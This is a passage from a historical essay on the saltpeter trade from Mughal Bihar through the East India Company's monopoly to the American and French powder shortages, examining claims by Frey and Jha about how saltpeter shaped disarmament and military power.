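| Used in Bihar | 190 | 5.5% |
| Sent to other parts of Bengal | 406 | 11.8% |
| Bought by the VOC | 1,046 | 30.3% |
| Bought by the English | 815 | 23.6% |
| Remainder | about 1,000 | 28.9% |
| Total | 3,458 | |

If the companies bought crude saltpeter instead, more than half the output has no known buyer. If they bought refined saltpeter, the remainder is 1,000 tonnes, which is more plausible because a group of Armenian merchants shipped 906 tonnes from Bihar in 1691–92. The two companies therefore probably took over half of Bihar's refined saltpeter, not 30 percent. The tonnages may also be too low. By Frey's own account, the nuniyas around Patna used a *man* of 31.7 to 38.5 kg. If the factors counted in local units, every figure would be 17 to 42 percent higher.

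The Indian share was small compared with exports, but at the lower rate it still came to almost 600 tonnes. People in India also used saltpeter to cool drinks, preserve grain, refine metals, dye cloth and make fireworks, and Jha can't say how much went to each use. Even if only a tenth of it became gunpowder, that was enough for nearly 8 million musket shots a year at 10 g of powder each. Gujarat and Awadh, west of Bihar, also made saltpeter.

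### A favour to the Ottoman sultan

Mughal officials generally did not object to selling saltpeter to people at war. In 1656, when the Dutch and the Portuguese were fighting over Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), Mughal nobles sent cargoes of it to Colombo. In 1684 a nawab's own ships carried saltpeter and opium from Patna to Aceh in Sumatra, which worried the Dutch.

The main exception came in 1692, when the Ottomans were at war with several Christian states. The sultan feared that Indian saltpeter would be used against his soldiers, and he asked the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb to stop the trade. Aurangzeb's chief minister banned exports from Bihar to keep saltpeter from the Ottomans' enemies, and the ban lasted until 1694, according to Jha.

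Frey mentions only a rumour that the Mughals might agree to such a request. The rumour roughly doubled the price at Patna, and the price did not fall when the rumour died out. The English records he cites date from the eighteenth century, so this was probably a second scare. Any merchants who remembered the first would have found it easy to believe.

There is little evidence that the ban itself had much effect in Europe. According to an English pamphlet of 1693, saltpeter cost £8 a hundredweight in England but only a third of that in the Netherlands, where the warehouses were full. Its author wanted Parliament to let private merchants import saltpeter and may have exaggerated the English price, since the Company's average selling price that year was £4.84. The Company had also imported none in 1691, before the ban. Dutch stocks were evidently large enough to outlast a short interruption.

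### The cartel of 1736

The European companies eventually tried to control saltpeter buying themselves. During a political crisis in Bengal in 1731–32, the French factor Joseph François Dupleix persuaded the other companies to buy it together. A treaty of 1736 gave the French, Dutch and English fixed shares of everything the asamiyas bought and put these agents under joint control. It shut out Danish, Swedish and Austrian merchants.

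Under the plan, a nuniya's agent could no longer set one company against another, and newcomers could not offer him a better price. But the saltpeter still had to travel hundreds of kilometres down the Ganges, and the treaty did not regulate the hiring of boats. The VOC hired them for itself. Its annual share rose from 978 to 1,631 tonnes, and it dominated the trade through the 1740s, although the English and French tried to turn the nawab against it.

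A river barge carried 150 to 200 tonnes, so the VOC's larger share would have filled only eight to eleven barges. During the few months of high water each year, the trade was easier to control at the boats than at the thousands of furnaces upriver. Pirates, landlords and even provincial officials attacked the convoys, and the companies paid for protection that the nawab's troops did not provide. The Dutch and English sent their own soldiers upriver as escorts. Frey is the only source here for the cartel's terms and collapse, but the explanation fits his account of the river trade in other years.

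Alivardi Khan, who ruled Bengal and Bihar from 1740 to 1756, wanted to keep the Europeans from fighting one another in his territory as they had in southern India. He leased the main trades to Indian merchants for limited periods and let the merchants dictate conditions to the companies. Amir Chand got the saltpeter lease, and his brother Deep Chand became military governor and judge of the district at the centre of the saltpeter-producing region. By 1750 the English owed the brothers 1.6 million rupees. The leases determined who profited from saltpeter exports but did not reduce them, and English purchases reached about 2,238 tonnes a year in that decade.

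### Armed landlords and a governor short of powder

Dutch records suggest that the nawab could not always get the powder he wanted, even with a lease, licences and a right of first purchase. In 1732 he demanded 500 man of saltpeter for his powder mill, and a Dutch captain called out his men to stop him from seizing several hundred bags. When Maratha horsemen raided Bengal in 1743, the nawab asked the Dutch for three or four man of gunpowder, 150 kg at most. The next year, horsemen appeared at the gate of the English office in Patna to demand 20,000 man of saltpeter, nearly as much as all the Bihar saltpeter used in India in 1688. It is not known whether the English gave in.

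Jha infers from these incidents that the Mughals had no reliable supply system and that each officer had to buy saltpeter on the open market. That may be a little too strong, because European merchants would have recorded disputes at their own warehouses but not an officer's routine purchases from other sellers. Still, a governor who sent cavalry to a foreign warehouse for saltpeter cannot have had a full magazine. His legal right to buy first was less useful once the saltpeter was in a company's warehouse.

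Frey and Jha also differ on how tight the licensing was. Frey describes a closed trade with a handful of authorised buyers. Jha finds hardly any restrictions on sale, and concludes that zamindars, the landlords who collected taxes and kept armed followers, could easily buy saltpeter if their own land did not produce it. Both can be right if the licences governed the hundreds of tonnes that moved through Patna but were loosely enforced on sales by the bag. The leaseholder wanted profit and lost little on such small sales, so he had little reason to police them.

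McNeill's thesis about artillery monopolies fits Mughal India badly. As Frey points out, Indian elites stayed well armed and able to defy the state. The peasants of the eastern Ganges plain went on serving as infantry for the Mughals after Sher Shah, and later for the British. Licences and leases brought the government revenue and some power over foreign merchants, but there is no sign that officials used them, or could have used them, to disarm the countryside.

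Some landlords got weapons from the licensed buyers. In 1709 Mughal officials accused the Dutch of supplying powder and lead to a local raja who was resisting the emperor. In 1717 the nawab had a heavy gun pulled out of the river and claimed that the VOC's men at Patna had given it, with other war supplies, to the chief of Bhojpur about two years before. The nawab made more trouble for the Dutch over it. By 1719 the nawab at Patna was at war with a rebellious chief at Bhojpur, and he asked the VOC for twelve cannon and a loan of 50,000 rupees.

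## The East India Company's monopoly and the disarming of India, 1757 to 1878

In early 1757 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj-ud-Daula, still leased out Bihar's saltpeter to merchants he favoured. That June, Robert Clive and the English East India Company's army defeated him at Plassey, north of Calcutta. Clive replaced him with Mir Jafar, a nobleman who had secretly agreed to change sides. Clive also used a false treaty to trick Amir Chand, the former saltpeter leaseholder.

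### From Plassey to Bedara

Mir Jafar had promised the Company more money than he could raise, and in 1758 he gave it the saltpeter lease. *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain* describes this as a perpetual monopoly over all production in Bengal and Bihar. In return, the Company agreed to pay as high a rent as any earlier leaseholder had.

The Company's forces had already seized the French base at Chandernagore, so the Dutch were the only serious European competitor left. Khwajah Wajid, an Armenian merchant who had held the lease in some of the years before Plassey, conspired with the VOC to bring in troops, who arrived from Batavia (now Jakarta) in October 1759. Clive decided to fight, even though Britain and the Netherlands were at peace and much of his private fortune was in Dutch hands. The Company's army ambushed and destroyed the Dutch expedition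 at Bedara.

For the rest of the Seven Years' War, British ships carried almost all the saltpeter that went from India to Europe. The Company's hold on Bihar was less secure. War broke out again in Bengal in 1763, enemy troops overran the Company's Patna office, and the saltpeter trade stopped until the Company won the battle of Buxar in 1764.

### Licences, quotas and smugglers

The Company kept most of the Mughal supply chain and put itself at the top. Its chief trading officer at Patna replaced the leaseholder as collector of the tax on each saltpeter furnace. The Patna brokers and their village agents still advanced money to the nuniyas, but the Company's Board of Trade now dictated the terms. Earlier, a broker who disliked the English price could hope for a better one from the Dutch, but after 1759 the Company decided how much saltpeter the Dutch could have.

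When peace came in 1763, the Company let the French and Dutch buy again, in amounts that it fixed. The VOC could take 1,600 tons a year at cost, almost exactly what it had bought annually when it dominated the trade in the 1740s, and could bid for more at auction. The Danes took about 350 tons, most of which they sold to German states. Frey concludes that the British wanted to raise revenue and make their European rivals depend on India for saltpeter, not to cut off their supply. The British could then withdraw the quotas in wartime, as they did when France and the Netherlands joined the American Revolutionary War.

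The Company also set quotas for allied Indian rulers. In the 1760s it allowed the raja of Banaras, upriver from Bihar, to make 175.7 tons of saltpeter a year for use in India. Later it pressed rulers to close their works and accept a yearly supply from the Company. It regarded nuniyas who worked without a licence, or sold to private buyers, as smugglers. By the 1790s, in the lands that the British controlled directly or through allies, most nuniyas had lost their trade, begun working in secret or gone to work for the Company.

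Apart from any wish to keep gunpowder from Indians, the Company had reason to watch the nuniyas' furnaces because they could also produce table salt, which it taxed heavily. In 1780 it put all salt-making in Bengal under its own agents and stopped private imports. According to Sinha's *Economic Annals of Bengal* (1927), salt brought in £321,912 in 1781 and £655,646 the year after. Saltpeter sales in England had earned the Company a profit of £5,381 in 1776. Officials who broke up unlicensed furnaces may have cared more about protecting salt revenue than about controlling gunpowder.

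The monopoly was also incomplete to the west. Awadh, a large state between Bihar and Delhi that depended on the Company, had its own saltpeter works. The British Resident there, the Company's representative at court, briefly ran a private monopoly and made a fortune selling saltpeter to the Company. When production in Bihar faltered, the authorities in Calcutta let merchants bring in saltpeter from Awadh. Awadh also traded small amounts of cloth and saltpeter to central India for iron ore.

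### How much of the world's saltpeter?

Frey's best-known claim is that by seizing Bengal the British gained mastery over 70 percent of the world's saltpeter production. He builds the figure in three steps:

- In the 1770s European ships carried about 4,500 tons of saltpeter a year from India.
- Frey assumes that total Indian output was at least half as much again, or 6,750 tons.
- He puts output elsewhere at 2,800 tons, made up of about 1,500 in Europe, 1,000 in East and Southeast Asia, and 300 in the Middle East.

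India's share is then 6,750 out of 9,550 tons, or 71 percent.

Only the export figure is reasonably firm. Frey gives no evidence for how much saltpeter Indians used themselves, and Jha thinks demand within India may have been "only modest". Frey's European total conflicts with his own figures for Russia (958 tons), France (761) and Sweden (255), which add up to 1,974 tons without Germany, Poland, Spain or Italy. He admits that nobody can know the total for East Asia. He infers that it was low partly because China bought Indian saltpeter, but he also reports single cargoes of up to 184.5 tons leaving China in the 1780s.

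The table shows how the share falls as each guess changes. The third row assumes that Indians used the same share of refined saltpeter across the whole country as they did in Bihar in 1688, about 17 percent by Jha's account. The 3,000 tons for East Asia in the last row is an arbitrary figure chosen to test the claim.

| Assumptions | India, tons | Elsewhere, tons | India's share |
|---|---|---|---|
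| Frey's own totals | 6,750 | 2,800 | 71% |
| Europe at 1,974 tons | 6,750 | 3,274 | 67% |
| Also, 17% of Indian output used at home | 5,422 | 3,274 | 62% |
| Also, East and Southeast Asia at 3,000 tons | 5,422 | 5,274 | 51% |

India was therefore very probably the world's largest producer, with between 50 and 70 percent of the total. Frey adds that this share held steady through the 1780s, as output elsewhere rose to 4,500 tons, because Indian exports more than doubled. But he also writes that the Company cut production as far as it could between 1780 and 1793 to keep the price from collapsing, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in exports.

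A larger problem is that the 70 percent covers all of India, much of which the Company did not rule in the 1770s. About 90 percent of the exports went through Calcutta, and these 4,050 tons were 42 percent of Frey's world total. The Company's real share was higher, because some of the saltpeter that Indians used at home also came from its territory, but it did not control the saltpeter works in Mysore, Gujarat or the Punjab.

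The Company's control over shipping was much tighter. A European government that wanted thousands of tons of cheap saltpeter had to get most of it from Calcutta, which made the port a chokepoint for foreign navies and armies. Calcutta mattered far less to an Indian ruler who had saltpeter earth in his own villages.

### A losing article

The monopoly made the Company little money. Frey reports yearly profits of £14,262 to £26,146 on saltpeter between 1772 and 1779, but says most years brought a net loss. Sinha finds a small profit in 1776, then three years of losses. They may be counting different things, and Frey warns that nobody has worked out what the Company earned from its sales to the Dutch, French and Danes in India. By September 1785, the directors in London were calling saltpeter "a losing article of our trade".

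Several things held down the price of saltpeter. Britain banned its export in wartime, which cut the Company off from foreign customers when they most needed powder. The European price fell by half between 1763 and 1793. Some of the Company's directors and shareholders also owned British powder mills and did not want to pay more for their raw material.

The Company kept shipping saltpeter partly because its ships needed heavy cargo at the bottom of the hold as ballast. Cotton cloth and raw silk made up most of the value of a homeward cargo but filled little of the hold. The Company also had to supply the British government. As early as 1683 it had agreed to deliver 1,050 tons to the Crown at £38 a ton.

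An Act of 1791 made this duty much more expensive by requiring the Company to sell a fixed amount of saltpeter in England at less than a third of what it cost to ship. Between 1793 and 1809, during the wars with France, the Company delivered 25,168 tons to the Ordnance Office, which supplied the army and navy, and about the same amount to private mills. Frey puts the Company's loss at £436,000, or about £17 a ton if the whole loss came from sales to the government and £9 if the mills paid the same low price.

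The British government got its saltpeter below cost, and the Company covered the difference out of its other income, much of which came from Indian taxpayers. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who campaigned against the Company's misrule, had already attacked the hidden losses of the saltpeter monopoly.

In 1811 the directors gave up the monopoly with relief, and private British merchants rushed into Patna. The nuniyas and brokers were used to a single buyer who paid advances every year, and they resisted the open market so strongly that the Company took the monopoly back in 1813. The nuniyas were still discontented, and in 1814 a group of them petitioned British officials but won only limited increases in pay.

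The trade shrank after the war, though it is unclear by how much. Frey gives 15,252 tons a year through Calcutta between 1815 and 1830 and calls this a third of the wartime amount. But the wartime deliveries he lists for Britain come to only about 3,000 tons a year. If 15,252 tons was the total for all fifteen years, the average would be about 1,000 tons a year, a third of the wartime deliveries to Britain. Or the yearly figure may be right and the comparison wrong.

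### Did the monopoly disarm Indian states?

Frey argues that the Company's control of saltpeter inside India did much to disarm South Asia in the early nineteenth century and prepared the way for full colonial rule. A ruler who closed his saltpeter works and took a yearly supply from Calcutta could not fight the Company for long. *The Nitrate That Shaped the World*, a study of the trade from 1700 to 1850, also links Indian saltpeter to British military supremacy, though its evidence extends well beyond India to the slave trade and the American fur trade.

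Frey's main example comes from Mysore, in southern India, whose ruler Tipu Sultan fought the Company until its troops killed him in 1799. That year the British took Sadashivagarh, a Mysore fort on the west coast. They found 100,000 musket balls there, enough powder to fire a quarter of them, and no saltpeter. Frey adds that Sadashivagarh was well supplied for an Indian fort, but that an average Company battalion carried more ammunition in its pouches.

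At 10 g a shot, the fort's powder for 25,000 balls would have weighed 250 kg, less than the lowest estimate of what could be made from one Bihar family's saltpeter in a season. The Fifth Madras Native Infantry, one of the Company's Indian battalions, with 888 men, fired 35,796 rounds at routine drill in 1818–19, so the fort's powder would not have lasted it through a year of target practice. The Company's troops were much better supplied, and practice with live rounds must have made them better shots.

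The empty magazine at Sadashivagarh is weaker evidence that the Company's monopoly in Bihar caused Mysore's shortage. Sadashivagarh was a single outpost at the end of a lost war. When the British stormed Tipu's capital, Srirangapatna, the same year, they captured more than 900 cannon, thousands of rockets and large stocks of powder. Mysore was also more than a thousand kilometres from Bihar, and southern India had saltpeter grounds around Salem, Coimbatore and Madurai. Tipu had to give up half his territory in 1792, including land around Salem. That loss, and a storekeeper's decision to keep powder at the capital, could explain the empty magazine just as well as the monopoly does.

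The Company's other enemies also had gunpowder. At Assaye in 1803, a Maratha army with about a hundred guns inflicted heavy losses on the British before it broke. The Sikh kingdom of the Punjab, which had its own saltpeter, built up such strong artillery that it came close to defeating the British in 1845. At Sobraon in February 1846, the British heavy guns ran out of ammunition after a few hours' firing because the army had not brought enough from its depots, and the infantry had to attack the Sikh trenches without their support.

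Even the quotas allowed more saltpeter than a village war would need. The 175.7 tons that the raja of Banaras was allowed to make would supply about 234 tons of powder, or 23 million musket shots. Frey thinks much of it went into fireworks, and notes that the amount was close to what all the American colonies normally needed in peacetime. A quota of that size might have stopped the raja from fighting a long war with siege guns, but it left enough powder for the muskets in his territory.

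### Why the Company won

Most historians do not treat saltpeter as the main reason for the Company's victories. In *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, Tirthankar Roy (2010) argues that several of the main Indian states shrank as they fought more battles, because they paid their commanders with tax rights and land and so had less income for the next campaign. Only the Company raised its revenue while it fought. It held Bengal, where an acre could produce up to four times as much as in the dry interior, and it gave landlords property rights that they could sell, in return for their obedience and taxes. It could therefore keep a growing regular army while its rivals relied increasingly on mercenaries.

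Roy asks why, if natural resources decided wars, Bengal and Awadh had earlier given way to Afghan and Maratha invaders from poorer regions. The same objection applies to Frey's argument. The nawabs of Bengal had governed the world's best saltpeter region for decades when the Company defeated them at Plassey.

*Empire and gunpowder*, a book on the Company's wars between 1757 and 1856, stresses manufacturing. Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs all remodelled their armies on European lines and kept inventing and improving weapons, but unlike the Company, they did not standardise production. The Company also had an efficient bureaucracy to run its supplies. A musket ball made for one bore may jam in a smaller barrel or fly wildly from a larger one, so an army needs a single pattern of musket to be able to send any box of cartridges to any regiment. Otherwise, troops may run short of usable cartridges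 in the middle of a battle even when the supply wagons are full.

Technology alone gave the Company no lasting lead. Tirthankar Roy points out that Indian rulers hired so many European officers and gunfounders that knowledge on the two sides converged, even as the results of battles diverged. He notes that these rulers, especially in Mysore, tried to control the trade in military equipment and make iron cannon under European supervision. Kaushik Roy (2011), in *The Hybrid Military Establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, argues that the British combined their own institutions with Indian soldiers, animals and resources, rather than bringing a finished military revolution with them.

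Saltpeter still matters in these accounts because the Company never had to worry about its supply of powder. In the early years it shipped saltpeter to England and brought powder back, so it did not need mills in India. According to Sinha, the directors planned to send 1,270 barrels of powder to Bengal in 1771. Later the Company built powder mills in India that were among the largest in the world. But this is procurement for its own army, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence that the monopoly deprived the Company's enemies of powder. Frey calls his own explanation partial and warns against technological determinism.

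### The rebels' powder in 1857

The largest revolt against the Company began in its own army. In May 1857 sepoys (Indian soldiers) at Meerut mutinied after rumours that the cartridges for the new Enfield rifle carried cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. They marched to Delhi, and within weeks most of the Company's Bengal Army had mutinied or been disarmed by British officers who feared it would. In Awadh, which the Company had annexed the year before, landlords and peasants joined in.

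By the time of the revolt, the Company no longer ran a saltpeter monopoly. Parliament had ended its trading business in 1833, and Indian contractors had taken over the saltpeter trade. The revolt therefore does not show what a strict monopoly could have done, but it does show how much powder and weaponry Indians could gather after a century of British control over Bihar.

The mutineers started with the army's own muskets and cannon. At Delhi, nine British staff blew up the arsenal inside the city on 11 May 1857, but much of its stock survived, and the rebels also got powder from the magazine outside the walls. For most of the summer they had more heavy guns than the British troops besieging them. The British were so short of large cannonballs that they paid camp followers to collect those the rebels had fired.

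When captured powder ran low, the rebels made more. A powder factory in Delhi employed several hundred people until it blew up on 7 August and killed most of them. The landlord Kunwar Singh led the revolt at Jagdishpur in Bihar, in the saltpeter country west of Patna. He belonged to the same clan as the Bhojpur chiefs who had fought the Mughal nawabs with Dutch guns. When British troops took his stronghold in August, they found a large store of ammunition. The British captured an underground magazine and gun foundries at Kalpi, on the Yamuna, in May 1858, a year after the revolt began.

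Rebel powder was often weaker than factory powder and fouled the barrel sooner, but it worked. Percussion caps were much harder to replace. Since the 1840s the Company had been giving its troops muskets that fired when a hammer struck a small copper cap filled with the explosive mercury fulminate. A villager who knew how to boil saltpeter could not make these caps, which required imported mercury, strong acid, trained chemists and machines that stamped thin copper to an exact size.

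A soldier needed one cap for every shot, so a sepoy without caps could not fire his musket, however much powder he had. As caps ran low, some rebels went back to matchlocks or altered their muskets to fire with a lighted match. This let them keep fighting, but they fired more slowly and had more misfires in the rain. Meanwhile, the British were receiving more of the Enfield rifles whose cartridges the sepoys had refused. These rifles could hit a man at several times the range of the old musket.

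Controlling percussion caps was more effective than controlling saltpeter had ever been inside India, because few people could make caps. The shortage slowed the rebels but did not stop them, since villages still had the older technology. Reinforcements from Britain, loyal troops from the Punjab and divisions among the rebel leaders did more to decide the war, which continued into 1859.

### From the powder mill to the household

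The British had sometimes confiscated weapons even before the revolt of 1857. After they annexed the Punjab in 1849, they ordered its inhabitants to hand in their arms and collected about 120,000. In September 1857, during the revolt, the government in Calcutta passed an act that regulated the manufacture, import and sale of arms and the right to keep them. Another act followed in 1860.

The most thorough search took place in Awadh, where officials collected nearly 200,000 firearms, more than half a million swords and hundreds of cannon between 1858 and 1859, and pulled down over 1,500 forts. Awadh had about 11 million people, so this was roughly one firearm for every sixty people, and they must have hidden others. Awadh had been a dependent ally of the Company for most of the previous century, and a British Resident had once run its saltpeter trade. If control of saltpeter had disarmed any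 Indian state, Awadh should have been among the first.

In the years after the Crown took over the government of India from the Company in 1858, it also raised the proportion of British soldiers in the army, kept nearly all the artillery in British hands, and usually armed Indian regiments with an older rifle than British regiments carried. These measures addressed the danger most obvious after 1857, a mutiny by soldiers the state had armed and trained.

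The Indian Arms Act of 1878, passed under the viceroy Lord Lytton, made controls on possession permanent across British India. Nobody could make, sell or import firearms without a licence, keep a gun or ammunition without one, or go about armed. Offenders faced up to three years in prison, or seven if they had tried to conceal the offence. The rules exempted Europeans and some favoured Indians, such as the Kodavas of Coorg in the south, who had stayed loyal. A farmer could apply for a licence to protect his crops, much as Japanese villagers had done, but a British official decided whether to grant it.

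Indian politicians resented the racial exemptions, and the Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, soon began asking the government to change the Act. Critics thought the Act was meant to keep Indians from fighting their rulers. The exemptions support this view, because a government worried only about crime would have had little reason to let almost any European keep a gun without a licence.

Saltpeter makers, meanwhile, kept working in large numbers. An act of 1861 required them to hold licences, mainly to stop them from selling untaxed salt. A survey in 1904–05, which Frey cites, found 399 small refineries in northern India exporting over 19,000 tons a year. The 281 in Bihar alone employed more than 50,000 people. The Arms Act required licences for items including percussion caps, fuses, gun-flints and machinery for making ammunition, but its definition of ammunition expressly left out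 lead, sulfur and saltpeter. The government could add them by special order.

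## Embargoes and home production: America and France, 1774 to 1815

Britain had more power over people overseas who relied on its ships for powder or saltpeter than over Indian villagers. Between 1774 and 1815 it tried to cut off two such opponents, its North American colonists and the French. The colonists had many guns but almost no powder industry, so they had to find another seller. The French expanded their existing state system for collecting saltpeter.

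### Powder houses and the order of October 1774

American towns and colonial governments kept their powder in magazines, small buildings set apart from houses in case of fire. In September 1774 General Thomas Gage, who governed Massachusetts and commanded the British army in North America, sent soldiers to empty the powder house in what is now Somerville, near Boston. They took about 250 half-barrels. False rumours of bloodshed spread, and thousands of armed men set out for Boston in what became known as the Powder Alarm. In December several hundred New Hampshire men overran a fort with a garrison of six and carried off about 100 barrels. The following April, Lord Dunmore, the governor of Virginia, had 15 half-barrels removed from the magazine at Williamsburg.

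*How Gun Confiscation Sparked the American Revolution*, an article in the gun-rights magazine America's 1st Freedom, presents these events as an attempt to disarm the colonists. The historian J. L. Bell disagrees. His *Arms (deliver’d by the Inhabitants in April 1775)* (Boston 1775, 2023) describes a contest over cannon and stored powder but finds no similar conflict over privately owned muskets and pistols. The main exception came after the war had begun, when Gage made the people of besieged Boston hand in their firearms before he would let them leave. They gave up about 1,800 muskets and 600 pistols. Elsewhere British officials targeted the powder magazines, where a few soldiers could seize a whole district's reserve in one morning.

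On 19 October 1774 the British government banned the export of arms and gunpowder to the colonies for six months, and later renewed the ban. It also wrote to tell governors to secure any suspect shipments. Governor Dunmore was away fighting a frontier war and did not acknowledge the letter for four months, according to Our American Revolution's *Dartmouth Orders Securing of Colonial Gunpowder*.

The ban gave colonists a reason to raid the magazines. An anonymous writer in the *New Hampshire Gazette* asked whether people who could not import arms had a right, for their own preservation, to seize those within reach. Britain still had to supply its friends in America despite the ban, and rebels could capture those shipments. In May 1775 the *Phillipa* left London for Savannah with 13,000 lb of powder for British troops, loyalists and trade with Native Americans. Rebels intercepted it, as *Enough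 Gunpowder to Start a Revolution* recounts.

### Many guns, little powder

The historian Brian DeLay argues in the American Historical Association's *AI and History plus Arms and American Revolutions* (2023) that British North America was extraordinarily well armed for its time. Slaveholders and settlers on Native land relied on guns, and the colonies needed militias because the empire had too few regular troops to defend them. Notes on a DeLay lecture in *Guns, Capitalism, and Revolutions in the Americas* (2015) cite an estimate of 150,000 privately owned guns. Most were not military weapons, and their owners were often unwilling to give them to the army.

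Powder was much scarcer. Dick (2013), in *The Gunpowder Shortage*, finds only one working mill in 1775, at Frankford in Pennsylvania, while Revolutionary War Journal's *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution* counts three. Massachusetts had recorded a powder mill as early as 1639, but from the 1750s colonists could buy British powder for less than it cost to make their own, so they let their mills decay. Dick gives price as the main reason for this decline, although British laws did discourage some colonial industries.

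*The Arms Trade and American Revolutions* (DeLay 2023) describes this dependence as part of an "informal arms control regime". European empires kept most arms production at home and supplied their colonists from there, so the colonists could not equip a long rebellion. The regime worked without anybody having to design it as a system of control, because colonists had bought the cheapest powder for a generation.

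The colonies had about 80,000 lb of powder when the war began. Shared among 150,000 guns, that was roughly 240 g each, or 24 shots at the 10 g charge used earlier, with nothing left for cannon. At Bunker Hill in June 1775 the rebels ran low on powder and had to withdraw, but by then they had killed or wounded more than a thousand British soldiers.

In August 1775 George Washington, who commanded the army besieging Boston, learned that the Massachusetts store held 36 barrels of powder. Harrington's *Ammunition Crisis at the Siege of Boston in 1775* says he had expected 308. The army had about half a pound of powder per man, and one of his generals recalled that Washington did not speak for half an hour after hearing the news. The shortage affected the cannon first, and in a letter quoted by Boston 1775 (2007), Washington wrote that it made his heavy artillery largely useless. He reportedly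 had his men move barrels of sand around to mislead British spies.

Washington begged the nearby colonies for powder and told their governors that "no quantity however small is beneath notice". *The Bermuda Powder Raids of 1775* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2014) reports that his council of war also approved a raid on the British magazine at Halifax, Nova Scotia. By 20 August powder was arriving daily. One shipment from Pennsylvania contained 2,136 lb. The British had not attacked during the worst weeks of the shortage, so the colonies had time to move their small reserves to Washington's army.

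### Where the rebels' powder came from

Stephenson's *The Supply of Gunpowder in 1776* (1925) estimates how much powder the rebels had obtained by the end of 1777 and where it came from.

| Source | Pounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On hand when the war began | 80,000 | 3% |
| Made from American saltpeter | 115,000 | 5% |
| Made in America from imported saltpeter | 698,000 | 30% |
| Imported as finished powder | 1,454,000 | 62% |
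| Total | 2,347,000 | 100% |

American mills produced about a third of the powder, but six-sevenths of what they made depended on foreign saltpeter. Output figures alone would therefore greatly overstate the colonies' self-sufficiency.

Congress had tried to change this by distributing a pamphlet on making saltpeter and offering half a dollar a pound for it. At the usual exchange rate, that was over £12 sterling a hundredweight, about two and a half times the East India Company's average price in London in 1693, when saltpeter was scarce. Massachusetts had collected 102,635 lb of saltpeter by June 1776, according to an editors' note in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 4*.

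If this saltpeter was good, it would have made about 137,000 lb of powder, more than Stephenson found for all the colonies together. His count may have missed some, but much of the saltpeter was probably impure or wasted at the mill. In a September 1776 letter (*Robert Treat Paine Papers, Volume 3*), Robert Treat Paine, a Massachusetts delegate to Congress, reported great success in making saltpeter but complained of "miserable trash" sold as gunpowder. Farmers could learn to boil saltpeter from a pamphlet, but the colonies had few experienced powder makers to refine and mill it.

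New mills were also slow and vulnerable. One mill could make at most 50 lb a day, by Goodrich's figure. Congress planned a much larger works at French Creek, Pennsylvania, to make eight tons a month, according to American Rifleman's *Washington's Gunpowder Shortage*. The works blew up in March 1777, and British troops destroyed what was left that September. By then many other mills were running out of saltpeter.

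In August 1775 islanders in Bermuda helped Americans steal about 100 barrels of gunpowder from the royal magazine there. Bermuda depended on American corn and rice, and Congress was about to cut off its trade. A ship that Washington had sent separately arrived weeks later, when the powder was already gone. In September Congress set up a secret committee to import up to 500 tons of powder.

The busiest market was St Eustatius, a small Dutch island in the Caribbean. The Dutch government had banned arms sales to the Americans to placate Britain. But according to HistoryNet, Maryland's agent on the island reported that the Dutch knew enforcing the ban would ruin their trade. A loyalist merchant complained that ships from the West Indies reached New England every day, each carrying some powder. The British navy could intercept only some of them.

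The main drawback of these imports was their price. In December 1775 the Rhode Island merchant John Brown offered Washington a ton of powder at 6 shillings a pound, 50 percent more than Washington had paid another supplier in October, according to Boston 1775's *John Brown’s Gunpowder for Sale* (2018). By mid-1776 Brown's firm was itself paying 14 shillings, according to Time. A dollar was worth 6 shillings in New England money, so all the finished powder in Stephenson's table would have cost about $1.5 million at Brown's first price and $3.4 million at the later one.

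DeLay argues in Harvard GSAS's *Was the American Revolution a War Against or for Empire?* that the British navy was seriously disrupting this trade by late 1776. The American army also lost large stores that November, including over 400,000 rounds at Fort Lee. Early in 1777, ships full of arms and powder began to arrive directly from France. The French and Spanish governments had secretly financed a trading company, run by the playwright Beaumarchais, to supply the rebels. Silas Deane, the American agent in Paris, arranged for almost a million pounds of powder in all, according to Dick.

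DeLay concludes that Britain would have recovered the colonies if France and Spain had not armed them and then entered the war. His argument is strong for a war between regular armies. Without imports, the rebels would have had 195,000 lb of powder for the first two and a half years, or about 35 tonnes a year, while Britain used over 1,600 tonnes a year. But 195,000 lb was enough for nearly nine million musket shots. Small bands might have fought on with it, even if they could not have besieged Boston or forced a British army to surrender at Saratoga in October 1777.

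Gunpowder remained scarce even with French help. In 1780 Henry Knox, the army's artillery commander, calculated that a siege of New York would need more powder than the army could expect to get that year.

### France after the loss of Bengal

The French had faced their own shortage during the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), when Britain's conquest of Bengal cut off their Indian saltpeter and they had to rely on traditional digging at home. They made 725 tons of powder a year, about half of what their officials thought they needed, according to *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain*. The French later blamed their defeat partly on this shortage.

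Frey calls the cost of this saltpeter staggering, at 600,000 livres for 761 tons, which he converts to £45,000. At the usual exchange rate of about 23 livres to the pound, however, it comes to £26,000, or £34 a ton, which is less than the £38 a ton the English company had agreed to charge its own government in 1683. The limited amount of saltpeter that French diggers could find and the burden on the people whose buildings they dug up were therefore bigger problems than the price the government paid.

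After the peace of 1763 the French could buy saltpeter in India again, within limits set by the British. Saltpeter production in France declined, partly because of cheap Indian imports, and the finance minister, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, did not reform it until 1775. He ended a private company's lease on the powder monopoly and put the work under a state board, the Régie des Poudres. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier, one of its four directors, moved into the Paris Arsenal and set up his laboratory there.

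Turgot also had the Academy of Sciences offer a prize for a better way of making saltpeter. The Academy awarded it in 1782 to two brothers named Thouvenel. Lavoisier was already a director and helped judge the entries, so Frey is mistaken in writing that he won the prize and got his post as a result. The Academy had hoped to encourage nitre beds, but these probably supplied only a small part of the increase that followed. Better management and steadier collection of old mortar and earth seem to have mattered more.

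French collectors, like English saltpetermen, had the right to dig on private property. Turgot wanted to end forced collection and encourage people to sell nitrate-rich earth instead. The government restricted digging in people's homes, but collectors could still work in many barns and stables, and French law kept some form of the right until 1819. Frey overstates the result in saying that the reform abolished forced collection.

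The output figures come from Frey, except the 1775 figure, which comes from Reviews in History. The last column is based on the assumption that powder is three-quarters saltpeter.

| Year | Saltpeter, tons | Powder it could make, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Years' War | 761 | 1,015 |
| 1775 | 832 | 1,109 |
| 1776 | 881 | 1,175 |
| 1784 | 1,273 | 1,697 |
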